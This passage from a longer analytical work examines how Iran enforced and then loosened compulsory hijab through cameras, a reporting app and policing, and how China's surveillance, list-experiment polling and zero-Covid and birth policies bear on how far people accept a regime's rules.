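Iran's police have used cameras, drones and a reporting app to enforce one of the Islamic Republic's oldest rules, that women must cover their hair in public. By the summer of 2026, many women in Tehran were openly ignoring the rule. The technology had made violations easier to detect, but people still had to decide what to do about them. Over the same few years, Iran had two uprisings, two wars and a new supreme leader.

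### A founding rule outside the constitution

Article 177 of Iran's constitution bars amendments to the Islamic basis of all laws, the authority of the supreme leader (the cleric who heads the state), and the democratic character of the government. It does not mention women's dress. Compulsory hijab rests on ordinary law, which parliament could repeal if the Guardian Council, a body of clerics and lawyers that vets legislation, accepted the repeal as compatible with Islam.

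Reza Shah banned the veil in 1936, and his police pulled it off women in the street. Enforcement lapsed after he abdicated in 1941. During the revolution of 1978–79, some women who did not normally wear a headscarf put one on to protest against his son's monarchy.

In early March 1979, less than a month after the monarchy fell, Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini said that women working in government ministries should wear hijab. Thousands of women marched in protest over the following days, and the government backed down, then introduced the requirement more gradually. Government offices required the headscarf from 1980, and a 1983 law made it compulsory for all women in public, with a punishment of up to 74 lashes. The 1996 penal code set a penalty of ten days to two months in prison or a fine.

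Compulsory hijab thus became a founding rule through practice and repetition. Unlike most of the regime's religious goals, it was one anybody could check by looking down the street.

### What Iranians tell pollsters

A law passed in 2000 requires Iran's culture ministry to survey the public's values regularly. The ministry published its first three surveys, in 2000, 2003 and 2015, but classified the fourth, from 2023. In February 2024 the chapter on religion leaked to the BBC's Persian service, and the analyst Ali Alfoneh described its findings in *Iran*, an article for the Arab Gulf States Institute. For the 2023 survey, interviewers questioned 15,878 randomly selected adults in person across all 31 provinces. Of these, 72.9% agreed that religion must be separate from the state, up from 30.7% in 2015.

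Opinion on hijab was more evenly divided. Some 45% disagreed that all women must wear it, 41% agreed, and most of the rest took neither side. That puts the legitimacy gap on the dress rule at about 45%, although some people may have taken "must" to mean a religious duty rather than a legal one. On another question, 38% said they had no problem with women who went without hijab, and 46% disapproved but did not interfere. That leaves at most 16% who might interfere, so most of the people who thought women must wear hijab did not interfere with those who went without it.

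Many respondents who wanted the clergy out of government were still religious. More than three-quarters of the sample believed in divine judgement after death, and 43% called themselves very or extremely religious. Since 73% wanted separation, at least 16% of the sample must have wanted it and been very religious, which is more than a third of the very religious.

People are less likely to voice dissent to a stranger asking questions for the government. Alfoneh notes that during early surveys the security services sometimes arrested people whose answers were ideologically out of line. Fear would have pushed answers towards the official view, so the true share in favour of separation may have been higher. If people were more frightened in 2015 than in 2023, some of the rise reflects greater candour rather than a change in opinion.

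The University of Maryland has surveyed Iranians since 2014, recently by telephone. *Iranian Public Opinion Soon After the Twelve-Day War* (Gallagher, Mohseni and Ramsay, 2025) draws on 1,000 interviews from September and October 2025, a few months after the June war with Israel and the United States. Callers dialled random landline numbers in every province and chose a random adult from each household. The response rate was 50%, high for a telephone poll. Almost two-thirds said women who do not observe hijab should be left alone, and that majority had been growing. Fewer than four in ten wanted policymakers to take religious teachings into account "a lot", though three-quarters wanted them considered at least somewhat.

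Roughly half also said they trusted the authorities of the Islamic Republic. The survey used landlines, so respondents knew that the caller had their home number. Gallagher and colleagues therefore asked about trust both directly and indirectly, since indirect questions generally let people reveal a view without openly admitting to it. Trust was only slightly higher when they asked directly, which suggests that fear accounts for only a small part of the reported trust. The comparison cannot correct for people who refused to talk, or for those with only a mobile phone, whom a landline sample misses. The war had also produced a surge of patriotic feeling, which may have benefited the government.

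GAMAAN, a research foundation registered in the Netherlands, gets much more hostile answers. It recruits people online with the help of Psiphon, a tool Iranians use to get round internet censorship, so respondents never have to speak to an interviewer. *Iranians' Political Preferences in 2024* (Maleki, 2025) reports that in June 2024, 68% said they would vote against the Islamic Republic in a free referendum and 20% said they would vote for it. Two-thirds thought government by religious law was a bad system. But 43% liked the idea of a strong leader who could ignore parliament and elections, so opposing clerical rule does not always mean supporting democracy.

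The weakness of this method is that respondents choose themselves. GAMAAN collected 77,216 answers from inside Iran and weighted them to match the literate adult population, which left an effective sample of 20,492, meaning the results were about as precise as those from a random sample of that size. Weighting can correct for having too many graduates or city dwellers, but not for whatever leads one person to install Psiphon and answer a political survey while a similar neighbour does neither. People who do both are probably more hostile to the government than average, although censorship is so extensive that many Iranians with no interest in politics also need tools like Psiphon.

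The presidential election later that month allowed a rough check. GAMAAN predicted a turnout of 22% to 35%, depending on whether undecided people voted. Two pollsters who used conventional interviews, one by telephone and the other face to face, both predicted 51%. The official figure was 40%, and Maleki warns that Iranian officials have inflated turnout before. GAMAAN came closer, and the other pollsters may have been given false answers, as in Franco's Spain, where many people claimed to have voted when they hadn't. But a good turnout forecast doesn't show that GAMAAN measured opposition correctly, since people abstain for many reasons.

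Surveys of religion in Iran can give very different results depending on their methods. In the World Values Survey, which covered Iran around 2000, 2005 and 2020, nearly everyone identified as Muslim. In GAMAAN's June 2024 survey, only 45% of women and 33% of men identified as Shia, the official branch of Islam. GAMAAN's sample is probably too secular, while the World Values Survey probably counts as Muslim many people whose religion is mostly a matter of family or caution. The World Values Survey is also a poor guide to when views changed, because its last two Iranian waves were fifteen years apart.

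These sources disagree most about the regime and least about compulsory hijab, where even the polls most likely to be distorted by respondents' fear found that more people opposed enforcement than supported it. Some of the disagreement about the regime is not error, because trust in the authorities differs from how someone would vote in a referendum. A person could trust the government to keep food in the shops during a war and still want another system.

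### Young and old

If a younger generation were turning against the founders' goals, opposition should be strongest among the young. GAMAAN's June 2024 survey shows this pattern only weakly.

| Age | Would vote against the Islamic Republic | Would vote for it | Regard regime change as a precondition for change | Support the revolution's principles and the supreme leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 71% | 20% | 42% | 10% |
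| 30–49 | 66% | 20% | 34% | 11% |
| 50 and over | 72% | 16% | 34% | 12% |

If a tenth of the adult population, all over 50, died and were replaced by people with the views of those now in their twenties, total opposition would fall by about 0.1 percentage points. Young people were no more likely than people over 50 to want change, though they favored more radical ways of achieving it.

Events changed total opposition much more. It stood at 71% in March 2019, 81% in December 2022 during the protests over hijab, 75% in February 2024 and 68% in June 2024. Cohort replacement cannot produce such a rise and fall, and it could hardly account for the drop in the last four months. The share of undecided people rose from 4% to 12% after the protests, so most of those who left the opposition did not become supporters.

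One lasting change was a fall in the share who supported the revolution's principles and the supreme leader, from 18% in February 2022 to 11% that December. It was still 11% in June 2024. Barely 2% of adults are replaced in ten months, too few to explain the drop, so if the samples were comparable, a good part of the regime's most committed supporters left it during the uprising and did not return.

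The flat age pattern may be partly a sampling artefact. Young Iranians use censorship-evasion tools routinely, but a 65-year-old who does so may be unusually critical of the government. If so, GAMAAN overstates opposition among older people more than among the young, and the true generation gap is wider than the table shows. Some of the opposition among the oldest respondents may also be a real cohort effect, because they were already adults in 1979 and can compare the Islamic Republic with the country before it, which no one under 45 can do from experience.

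Age plausibly matters more for religious belief and dress than for opposition to the regime, since people of any age can want a new government because of inflation or corruption. The national totals that Alfoneh reported can't show whether it does, because they aren't broken down by age. But they do limit how much generational replacement could explain. Support for separating religion from the state rose from 31% to 73%. Roughly a sixth of adults in 2023 had come of age since 2015. Even if all of them supported separation and nobody else had changed their mind, support would have risen to only about 42%. Most of the rise must have come from older people who changed their minds or became more willing to say what they thought.

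The best evidence on dress is what people wear. Karimi and Lister (2026), in *Iranian women defy efforts by hardliners to enforce wearing of hijab*, found defiance especially widespread among young women. A student in her early twenties from a wealthy part of Tehran told AP (*Iran hesitates to enforce headscarf rules amid war, economic pressures*, 2026) that she covers most of her arms and legs and feels overdressed beside her friends. But a woman in her mid-thirties had recently gone to a government office without a scarf, and many women who now go bareheaded wore one until 2022, so they changed their behaviour as adults. Some had probably disliked the scarf all along and stopped wearing it once enough others had, much as in Kuran's account of East Germany.

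### From patrols to cameras

In 2022 the morality police, who patrolled for women in what they considered improper dress, detained Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old Kurdish woman also known as Jina. She died in custody on 16 September, and the arrest led to a nationwide uprising under the slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom". Security forces killed more than 500 people and arrested thousands, according to AP, but the authorities then eased enforcement of the dress rules to keep the peace.

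After that, remote enforcement had an obvious appeal, since the authorities could send a text message instead of forcing someone into a van in front of a crowd. The UN Human Rights Council's *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025) gives the fullest account of how it worked. Iran did not let the investigators in, so they relied on interviews, court papers, videos and official announcements. In a *Clarification Note*, the Iranian government dismissed the inquiry's work as claims arranged to reach conclusions chosen in advance.

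To enforce the hijab law, the authorities first had to notice uncovered women. They extended street camera coverage in April 2023 and reportedly used artificial intelligence to pick out women on foot and in cars. In April 2024 Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran reportedly installed facial recognition at its entrance. The following month the authorities flew a camera drone at the Tehran book fair and used others on the resort island of Kish. Police also watched social media, and one commander announced that his force had blocked 21 popular Instagram accounts.

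It is less clear how well the software could identify people by their faces. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, notes that experts still disagree about whether the authorities used facial recognition during the 2022 protests, but says the technology has definitely spread since.

The rule was easier to enforce in cars, because a number plate identifies the owner. The police had an app called Nazer, Persian for "observer", which they shared with state-vetted members of the public. A user who saw a woman breaking the rule in a car chose "improper hijab" or "removal of hijab" from a menu, then entered the plate, place, date and time. The app flagged the vehicle and immediately texted its registered owner, who might be the woman's father or husband. In September 2024 the police extended the app to taxis, ambulances and public transport.

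The message warned that police would impound the car if the owner ignored it. After that, police could stop a flagged car anywhere. One woman said a camera near an airport had recognised her plate and alerted the police, who took the car. Officers left another woman and her family beside a highway near Tehran. To recover a car, the owner had to go to a police station, sometimes queue for hours with hundreds of others, and pay parking and administrative fees.

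Some cases went to court, where judges relied on "pictures submitted by the police" or reports from the security forces. Most of the women whose cases the inquiry examined were fined, and at least one had her bank account closed. In another case, a judge replaced a flogging with a fine after considering mitigating circumstances such as remorse. The state also punished businesses that served uncovered women. HRANA, an Iranian human rights group, counted at least 365 closures in 2024, and the authorities temporarily shut the Tehran office of Turkish Airlines.

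Sending the warning was the most nearly automatic step, though with Nazer even that began with a person's report. Police officers had to stop the cars, guards had to turn students away from the university gate, and judges had to convict. The Stimson Center reports that in three months of 2023 the authorities said they had sent a million text messages, seized 2,000 cars and referred just over 4,000 repeat offenders to the courts. With one car seized for every 500 messages, a woman who ignored a warning had a good chance of facing no further action.

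Officials could also relent. In June 2024 the police announced the release of 8,000 impounded cars to mark a religious holiday. That October the head of Tehran's police said his force would return vehicles seized through Nazer because so many people had complained or enquired.

The state continued to use violence alongside the technology. In April 2024 the police launched the Noor ("light") plan, which sent officers back into the streets across the country. The Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects the Islamic system, deployed teams they called "ambassadors of kindness". Videos that the inquiry verified show officers hitting women and pushing them into vans. HRANA estimated that the state took action against 30,629 women over their dress in 2024 and arrested at least 644 of them.

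In July 2024 an officer in northern Iran shot at a moving car and paralysed a passenger, Arezou Badri. Police said that the driver had ignored an order to stop and that the shooting had nothing to do with hijab. An inquiry found that police had already registered the car for hijab violations. If that record is why police tried to stop the car, an automated list led to the encounter, but an officer made the decision to shoot.

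### The suspended law and the war

While the police were expanding surveillance, parliament was preparing harsher penalties. A new "hijab and chastity" law set fines of up to the equivalent of $12,000 and prison terms of up to ten years, made businesses responsible for their customers' dress, and called for more surveillance. It was due to take effect on 13 December 2024, but the Supreme National Security Council, which coordinates defence and security policy, suspended it the next day, as the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025) records. A government spokeswoman later explained that some provisions could have had social consequences.

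President Masoud Pezeshkian, who took office in 2024, had promised gentler enforcement. But by March 2026 he had neither signed the law nor abandoned it, and the older penalties remained in force. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026) describes continued pressure through 2025. Women in three provinces still received warning texts, and between June and October the authorities closed at least 50 cafés, restaurants and other establishments for serving women without hijab. In October 2025 an official in Tehran announced squads totaling 80,000 volunteers to monitor dress.

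Protests over the economy broke out on 28 December 2025 and soon turned into demands for the end of the Islamic Republic. On 8 January 2026 the government cut internet and telephone connections, and the killing then escalated. Witnesses described security forces firing shotguns, rifles and heavy machine guns at crowds. An official body put the death toll at 3,117. A human rights organisation whose figures the UN Human Rights Council considered credible estimated more than 7,000 deaths, including up to 6,500 protesters and at least 200 members of the security forces. It also estimated that the authorities had arrested over 50,000 people by mid-February.

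On 28 February the United States and Israel began a new wave of air strikes on Iran. The strikes killed Ali Khamenei, supreme leader since 1989, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him. At the height of the fighting, women without headscarves often appeared at pro-government gatherings and even in state media, according to Karimi and Lister. One carried an Iranian flag and said she was proud of her husband, who was in the military.

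Kaviani reported in *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?* (2026) that by the end of June the morality patrols had largely disappeared from the streets and uncovered hair was common. The shift was uneven, and the law had not changed.

Officials began to push back in July. On 19 July they closed at least seven cafés and restaurants in Tehran, and Iranian media reported closures in about half a dozen cities that month. Prosecutors in the eastern province of South Khorasan shut ten cafés, and in August Tehran's prosecutor threatened serious action against cafés and clothes shops. The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian judiciary cracks down on hijab compliance* reports that the head of the judiciary, Gholamhossein Mohseni-Ejei, complained that "nudity" in the streets distressed religious people.

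This had not become a general crackdown by mid-September. AP found that the closures in Tehran had been brief and had not spread, while women were dancing at pavement concerts and sitting at cafés in crop tops. Penalties could still be severe, and one singer said she had received four years in prison after performing in public. Hardliners were holding nightly rallies, and even there a few women wore no headscarves. Many of the calls for stricter enforcement came from people linked to the supreme leader's office. It was unknown whether Mojtaba Khamenei agreed with them, because he had not appeared in public or released any recording since taking power.

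### Why the rule gave way

One explanation is that so many people rejected the rule that the state could no longer enforce it. Women kept going out without hijab through the Noor plan, the impounded cars and the closures, and few of their neighbours were willing to interfere. The government suspended the law because it feared the reaction. Pouran Nazemi, an activist and former political prisoner in Tehran, told AP that the leaders "are afraid of protests".

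But the legitimacy gap was already wide when the patrols were most active. A 2014 survey, which President Hassan Rouhani's office published in 2018, found that about half of Iranians thought the state should not decide whether women wear hijab. The authorities kept arresting women for years afterwards. Opposition became a much more serious problem for them in 2022, when one death in custody led to months of revolt.

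The other explanation is that the regime gave up a rule to keep its power. Its conduct in January 2026 is strong evidence for this. Leaders who tolerated bare heads had thousands of people killed when crowds demanded the end of the system. They also described their restraint as temporary. Gholam Ali Haddad Adel, a politician and the new supreme leader's father-in-law, said "wartime conditions" kept leaders from acting on headscarves as they should. Hossein Taeb, who heads the Basij militia, told his commanders to deal with the matter without harming internal cohesion.

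The headscarf rule was also a convenient one to give up. Because Article 177 does not mention it, leaders could stop enforcing it without touching the supreme leader's authority or admitting that they had changed a founding principle. They left the law in place, which kept the option of resuming enforcement. The concession still angered the religious conservatives on whom the regime most depends.

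Popular resistance best explains why the leaders had to concede something, and concern for their own survival best explains their choice of concession. Disobedience over the headscarf was easier to tolerate than a march on a government building, because it was spread across millions of separate errands and threatened nobody's hold on office. The concession narrowed the legitimacy gap on dress, since the state was enforcing less of what people rejected, but it did little for the wider gap, as the January protests showed.

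The two explanations imply different outcomes when the war ends. If the leaders have only been avoiding trouble, they may send the patrols back once they feel safer. If public rejection is what stops them, it will outlast the war and may grow the longer they wait. Iranian law holds girls criminally responsible from age nine, and those who reached that age in 2022 turned thirteen in 2026. Some of them may never have worn a headscarf outside school, so the police would have to force a new habit on them rather than just make them keep an existing one, as they did with their mothers.

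## China: digital surveillance and high reported support

Iran's leaders fixed a rule about how women dress and then struggled to enforce it. The Chinese Communist Party has fixed little except its own right to govern, and has reversed many rules it once enforced, including those on farming, property and family size. In surveys, around nine in ten Chinese people say they support their government. But the state watches them closely, which gives them a reason to say this even if they don't believe it.

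### The Four Cardinal Principles

On 30 March 1979 Deng Xiaoping, who was becoming China's most powerful leader, told a Party meeting that the country must uphold four principles: the socialist road, the dictatorship of the proletariat, the leadership of the Communist Party, and Marxism-Leninism and Mao Zedong Thought. For months people had been putting up posters in Beijing, some calling for democracy. The day before the speech, police had arrested Wei Jingsheng, one of the best-known poster writers. The Four Cardinal Principles marked the limit of the criticism Deng would allow. They entered the preamble of the 1982 constitution, and in 2018 the legislature added the Party's leadership to Article 1.

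Unlike Iran's constitution, China's has no clause that forbids amendment, so two-thirds of the National People's Congress could change any part of it. The Party doesn't need such a clause because it controls the Congress. The will of the Party's own leaders protects its leadership of the country.

The meaning of socialism has been much more flexible. Constitutional amendments legalised private business in 1988, replaced the planned economy with a "socialist market economy" in 1993 and declared lawful private property inviolable in 2004. By then the Party was admitting private entrepreneurs as members.

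This flexibility probably keeps the legitimacy gap smaller. Three-quarters of the Soviet emigrants interviewed in 1983 rejected state control of agriculture, and by then China was already letting families farm their own plots. But flexibility can't satisfy people who object to the Party's monopoly on power. And if others accept the monopoly because it has made them richer, they may stop accepting it when growth slows.

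### What successive cohorts say

In the 2018 World Values Survey, 94.6% of Chinese respondents said they trusted the national government. In the 2015 Asian Barometer, a survey of East and Southeast Asian countries, 86.7% of Chinese respondents said they trusted the national government, but only 63.7% said they trusted their local government.

Researchers disagree about the trend. According to The China Project's *Do Chinese people support their government?*, Harvard's Ash Center surveyed more than 31,000 people between 2003 and 2016 and found that satisfaction with the government was higher than ever. But *Temporal dynamics of political trust in China*, using other surveys, found that trust in both central and local government fell between 2002 and 2012, and that cohort differences contributed strongly to the fall. These findings may both be right, since people can be satisfied with public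 services and still trust officials less.

Values differ slightly between generations. In Zhong and Inglehart's *China as Number One?* (2024), the contributor Yu Yan counted how many of five postmaterialist goals people chose in World Values Surveys from 1995 to 2018. The table gives the average number for each cohort.

| Years of birth | Mainland China | Taiwan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1945 | 1.16 | 1.14 | 1.38 |
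| 1946–1955 | 1.17 | 1.36 | 1.83 |
| 1956–1965 | 1.22 | 1.39 | 1.94 |
| 1966–1975 | 1.33 | 1.44 | 2.15 |
| 1976–1985 | 1.46 | 1.62 | 2.29 |
| 1986 onwards | 1.53 | 2.05 | 2.42 |

Mainland China had one of the narrowest generation gaps of the nine societies in the study. Yan had expected it to have the widest, because its economy had grown fastest. The oldest people in Taiwan and on the mainland gave nearly identical answers, while the youngest were half a point apart. Taiwan became a democracy in the 1990s, but it is also richer, so the comparison cannot show whether politics or prosperity caused the difference.

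The mainland average also fell from 1.39 in 2013 to 1.32 in 2018. About a twelfth of the adult population is new after five years, and this change alone should have raised the average by about 0.03. The average among people who were already adults must therefore have fallen by about 0.1 points. This fits the case Brym and Inglehart disagreed about, where adult Chinese had also become more materialist although the theory implied they should not.

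Political values changed direction at about the same time. *How modernization theory has stumbled in China* (2023), using five rounds of the Asian Barometer from 2002 to 2019, found that liberal values spread until the mid-2010s and then declined. The decline was much faster among better-educated people and those who followed the media most. *The Paradox of Progress* (Wu, 2025) found that younger people were more liberal on some questions, but their overall outlook remained closer to the values the Party endorses.

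*Do Xi's Children Support the Government More than Ever?* (Yeo, 2022) examined attitudes to rules rather than general values. It analysed 71,323 answers from the Chinese General Social Survey between 2010 and 2018 about limits on free expression, the one-child policy and *hukou*, the household registration system that ties many public services to a person's official home. Support for these restrictions fell from the cohort that grew up under Mao to the one that grew up under Hu Jintao, who led the Party from 2002 to 2012. It returned to roughly the Mao cohort's level among those who grew up under Hu's successor, Xi Jinping.

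Yeo's youngest respondents were born in 2000, so the surveys covered Xi's cohort only at the start of adulthood. So few years of data make it hard to tell a cohort effect from a period effect. Still, none of these studies supports a forecast that each new Chinese cohort will want more freedom than the last.

Nationalism may be part of the explanation. Yan pointed to a wave of online attacks, encouraged by official media, on the United States and on ideas such as liberty and human rights. The essayist Tanner Greer thinks that the Chinese most open to the West came of age in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and that younger people formed their view of America while China rose and the United States blundered. He calls this a purely subjective judgement. If he is right, leaders from the more open cohort will reach the top in the late 2030s. They could change the Party without opposing it, as Gorbachev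 changed Soviet socialism while believing he was saving it.

### Asking without asking

All these surveys depend on honest answers. A list experiment lets people admit a view without telling anyone that they hold it.

Suppose researchers randomly divide 2,000 people into two equal groups. Each person in the first group reads three harmless statements, such as "I like to cook", and reports only how many are true of them. The average is 1.5. The second group reads the same three statements plus "I support the country's leader", and averages 2.2. Because the groups are otherwise alike, the extra 0.7 must come from the added statement, so about 70% of people agree with it. But the researchers can't tell whether a person in the second group who answered "two" is a supporter.

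The secrecy makes the estimate less precise. In this example, the margin of error would be around seven percentage points, compared with about two if all 2,000 people were asked directly. The method also fails to protect anyone who agrees with every statement or with none, since their total reveals each of their answers.

The earliest prominent study of this kind in China found little concealment. Wenfang Tang included a list experiment in the World Values Survey of 2012–13, and it measured trust in the national government only 4 points lower than direct questioning did. Critics objected that others could check some of his harmless statements, such as attending a sports match every week, and that people sometimes counted on their fingers in front of the interviewer. In *Support for government in China*, Hickel compared Tang's result with four later studies, three of which estimated support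 for or trust in national leaders or the central government at 62%, 66% and 77%.

In the fourth, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick ran two online surveys in June and November 2020, each with about 2,000 people chosen to match the census. They asked the same questions directly and through list experiments.

| Statement | Agreed when asked directly (June) | Agreed according to the lists |
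|---|---|---|
| I support Xi Jinping's leadership | 94% | 65–70% |
| The government works for the people | 91% | about 65% |
| China's system of government is best | 86% | just over 50% |

Direct questions overstated support by more than 25 points on average. A comparable study of support for Vladimir Putin in Russia found a difference of only 7 points. Nearly 40% of the Chinese respondents indicated through the lists that fear of repression kept them from protesting, but few said so when asked directly. Carter, Carter and Schick regard even the lower support figures as upper limits, because some respondents may have suspected that the authorities were watching the online survey.

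Careless answers could push the figures the other way. People who pick a number at random will average 1.5 on a list of three statements and 2 on a list of four, and that difference of 0.5 would be read as 50% support. But about three in five people would have had to answer at random to lower measured support for Xi from 94% to 67%, and the results hardly changed when the researchers removed inattentive respondents. Much of the difference is therefore probably due to people concealing their views.

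However, *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) cites experiments in which people's answers were no more politically correct when they heard that the Party was connected with the survey. They may have been answering honestly, or they may assume that the authorities can see every survey.

In the list experiments, the legitimacy gap for the system of government was up to about half the population. It could be smaller, because people who neither agree nor disagree that the system is best have not rejected it. Concealed opposition did not vary consistently with age. Support did not vary with education when people answered directly, but in the list experiments those with a college education were more supportive than those who had left school early. This differs from the last Soviet decades, when educated people were the critics.

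### Does surveillance reduce protest?

Police departments tend to buy facial recognition after unrest, so a simple comparison could make the software appear to cause protests. To avoid this problem, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, matched 9,267 reports of protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with local governments' purchasing records. A rise in unrest of one standard deviation, a measure of how much a figure usually varies, led to a rise of 0.2 standard deviations in facial recognition purchases in the next quarter.

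To test whether the purchases reduced unrest, the researchers used the weather, which affects how much people protest but is outside police control. They predicted unrest in each area from the local weather and whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. Then they checked whether the same protest-friendly weather led to less unrest where the police already owned more of the technology.

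One standard deviation more police facial recognition cut the effect of good weather on protests by about a quarter, and by half where police had also bought high-resolution cameras. The first estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from almost no reduction to about half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no difference, which suggests that the results do not simply reflect better-run or more modern cities. Police departments that bought the technology also hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

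*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) examines how surveillance can change a government's other choices. It studies an earlier system, the Golden Shield, a police network that links population databases, identity checks and internet monitoring. If a known petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing to complain to the central government, the system alerted the local police, but officers still had to stop the journey in person.

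Local governments finished the system at different times, so Xu could compare how counties changed with and without it. Spending on police, prosecutors and courts later rose 4–12% more in places that completed the first stage by 2005 than elsewhere. In a second stage, 660 counties tested street camera systems in three waves ending in 2012. Political detentions there nearly doubled, from a low base of 0.13 per county per year. The detention figures include only cases that human rights organisations recorded.

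Welfare spending grew more slowly in the counties that finished the first stage early. Xu's explanation is that a government that can't tell committed opponents from people with ordinary complaints has to keep everyone reasonably content, but once it can identify the opponents, arresting them costs less. If so, surveillance may widen the legitimacy gap even as it reduces protest, because it gives rulers less reason to offer people what they want.

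*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, presented in August 2026, tries to separate the effect of watching people from the effect of identifying them. It located street cameras in 8.2 million photographs and compared their positions with those of 136,330 protests. In the most heavily monitored places, cameras reduced protest within about 200 metres, though some protests seem to have moved a few streets away. Cities with more cameras did not have reliably fewer protests overall, but cities with facial recognition did, and the difference was greatest where cameras were densest. This is probably because the software lets police reach organisers before a crowd forms.

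The effect on ordinary obedience may not last. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, studied two pilot projects that happened to coincide with national surveys. New surveillance made people noticeably more compliant at first, but the effect faded as they got used to it and learned what they could get away with. Adding more surveillance did not restore the effect. In Xu's data, too, the difference in detentions between pilot counties and others had disappeared by 2017, perhaps because police had already arrested most activists or because people had learned to hide.

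### Zero-Covid and the health code

From 2020 to 2022, China tried to stop every outbreak of Covid-19 through mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns. A phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red health code based on data such as test results and travel. Someone with a red code could not enter a shop or board a train. In principle, the decision was automated, and the guard at the door only had to check the colour.

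Officials could still interfere with the system. In June 2022, people who travelled to Zhengzhou to demand savings frozen by several rural banks found that their codes had turned red, although they had no link to an outbreak. More than 1,300 depositors received red codes this way. The system enforced these false codes as efficiently as it would have enforced correct ones. After a public outcry, the authorities punished five officials.

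Lockdowns also took enormous amounts of labour from neighbourhood committees and volunteers, who delivered food, organised tests and kept people indoors. Deng, Demes and Chen, in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, describe this combination of digital technology and grassroots organisation as typical of surveillance under Xi. In some places with close social networks, local organisers kept control despite poor equipment, while some better-equipped places with weaker ties struggled.

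By late 2022 the highly infectious Omicron variant was making outbreaks much harder to stop. On 24 November a fire in a block of flats in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people. Much of the city had spent more than 100 days under restrictions. Many people believed the restrictions had slowed the residents' escape or the rescue, which officials denied. Over the next few days crowds gathered in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, many holding blank sheets of paper. Some in Shanghai called for Xi and the Party to step down.

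Facial recognition did not prevent these protests. It works best against organisers whom police already know, and this movement had few, like the crowds in Leipzig in 1989. Zero-Covid had also given people in distant cities the same grievance at the same time, so each could guess that many others shared it. Surveillance was more useful afterwards, when police traced and questioned participants. Some of them suspected that police had identified them through their phones.

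On 7 December the government abandoned most of the restrictions. Protest was one reason, but the government had already relaxed some rules on 11 November, local governments were running short of money, and the virus was spreading anyway. The protests probably affected the timing more than the eventual decision. The change came with little preparation, and Zhong and Inglehart's book notes the mass infections and large number of deaths that followed that winter.

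Xi had identified himself closely with the zero-Covid policy, but it was not one of the Four Cardinal Principles, so he could drop it without giving up any claim to rule. Iran's leaders similarly let women go bareheaded but fired on crowds that wanted to end the Islamic Republic.

### Limiting births and raising them

Birth policy lasted much longer. China introduced the one-child policy in 1979–80. By then, a campaign for later marriage and smaller families had already helped reduce fertility from nearly six children per woman in 1970 to below three. Officials monitored pregnancies, fined parents and dismissed some from their jobs. In many places they forced women to have abortions or sterilisations. Doctors carried out more than 20 million sterilisations in 1983 alone.

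Rural families resisted the one-child policy, especially those without a son, and from 1984 many provinces let rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl. Officials couldn't rely on force alone. Mattingly argues that the state carried out unpopular policies, including this one, partly through local civil society groups, whose members had influence over their neighbours.

The government allowed all couples two children from 2016 and three from 2021. Births still fell from about 17.9 million in 2016 to 7.9 million in 2025. The one-child policy caused part of the decline by leaving fewer women of childbearing age, but women are also having fewer children each, about one on average. In 2025 the government began paying parents 3,600 yuan (about $500) a year for each child under three, which is small compared with the cost of housing or schooling, or the loss of a mother's career.

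The state can easily detect a birth and impose a fine, but a couple who have no second child have broken no rule. Better surveillance would not help much, since the state already knows who has children. To raise the birth rate, it would need to make parenthood more attractive or use a kind of coercion that it has so far avoided. People may agree that the country needs more babies and still decide against having one, so low fertility does not show that they reject the government's goal.

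### Approval, concealment and persuasion

Taken at face value, the list experiments suggest that roughly 50–70% of the population support the leadership or the system even when they can answer in secret. Another 25–35% say they do only when asked directly, and the rest do not claim to support it at all. Neither genuine approval nor concealed dissent alone can explain the 90% figures.

Many people have good reasons to approve of the government. Average income grew by more than 8% a year between 1996 and 2017, and some people welcome the surveillance itself. According to the University of Oxford's *Surveillance cameras boost locals' sense of safety*, higher spending on cameras made local residents feel safer, but it helped migrants only if they had strong ties to their neighbours. This approval may depend on people knowing little about how the authorities use the technology. In the *Knowing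 Is Disturbing* experiment, Chinese people who read about digital surveillance and censorship became only slightly more angry or afraid, but their positive feelings dropped sharply.

The third possibility is that the state has taught people to want what it offers. A study of new school textbooks found that they moved students' opinions in the direction the government intended. The turn away from liberal values in the mid-2010s also fits, because it was fastest among people who had the most schooling and followed the media most closely. But these people would also know best which answers had become unsafe under Xi, so some of them may have been hiding their views. In the 2020 list experiments, educated people were more supportive than others when they could answer in secret, though not when asked directly, which suggests that concealment is not the full explanation. Their support may come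 from persuasion or from having better jobs.

A long economic slowdown would help distinguish these explanations. Support that depends on rising incomes should fall, especially among young people, whose official unemployment rate passed 21% in June 2023, while support learned at school should hold up better. Researchers can still look for this difference because political surveys continue in China despite tighter controls under Xi, according to China Leadership Monitor, though they would have to ask indirectly.

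## Religious communities whose doctrine stays fixed

Most religious communities in democracies have no police, so they show what happens to a fixed doctrine when people are free to leave. A Catholic who dislikes a church teaching can ignore it, stop going to Mass or join another church without being arrested. People in China who dislike Communist Party rule cannot opt out of it in the same way.

### Catholics and contraception

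In July 1968 Pope Paul VI issued *Humanae Vitae*, a letter of papal teaching that reaffirmed the Catholic Church's ban on artificial contraception. Couples could still limit their families by avoiding sex on fertile days. Many Catholics had expected him to relax the ban, because most members of a papal commission on birth control had recommended a change.

The demographers Charles Westoff and Larry Bumpass found that by 1970 about two-thirds of married Catholic women in the United States were using birth control methods the church forbade, up from about 30% in 1955. Among those under 30, the figure was about three-quarters. Use had also risen among women who took communion at least once a month, so the change was not confined to people drifting away from the church.

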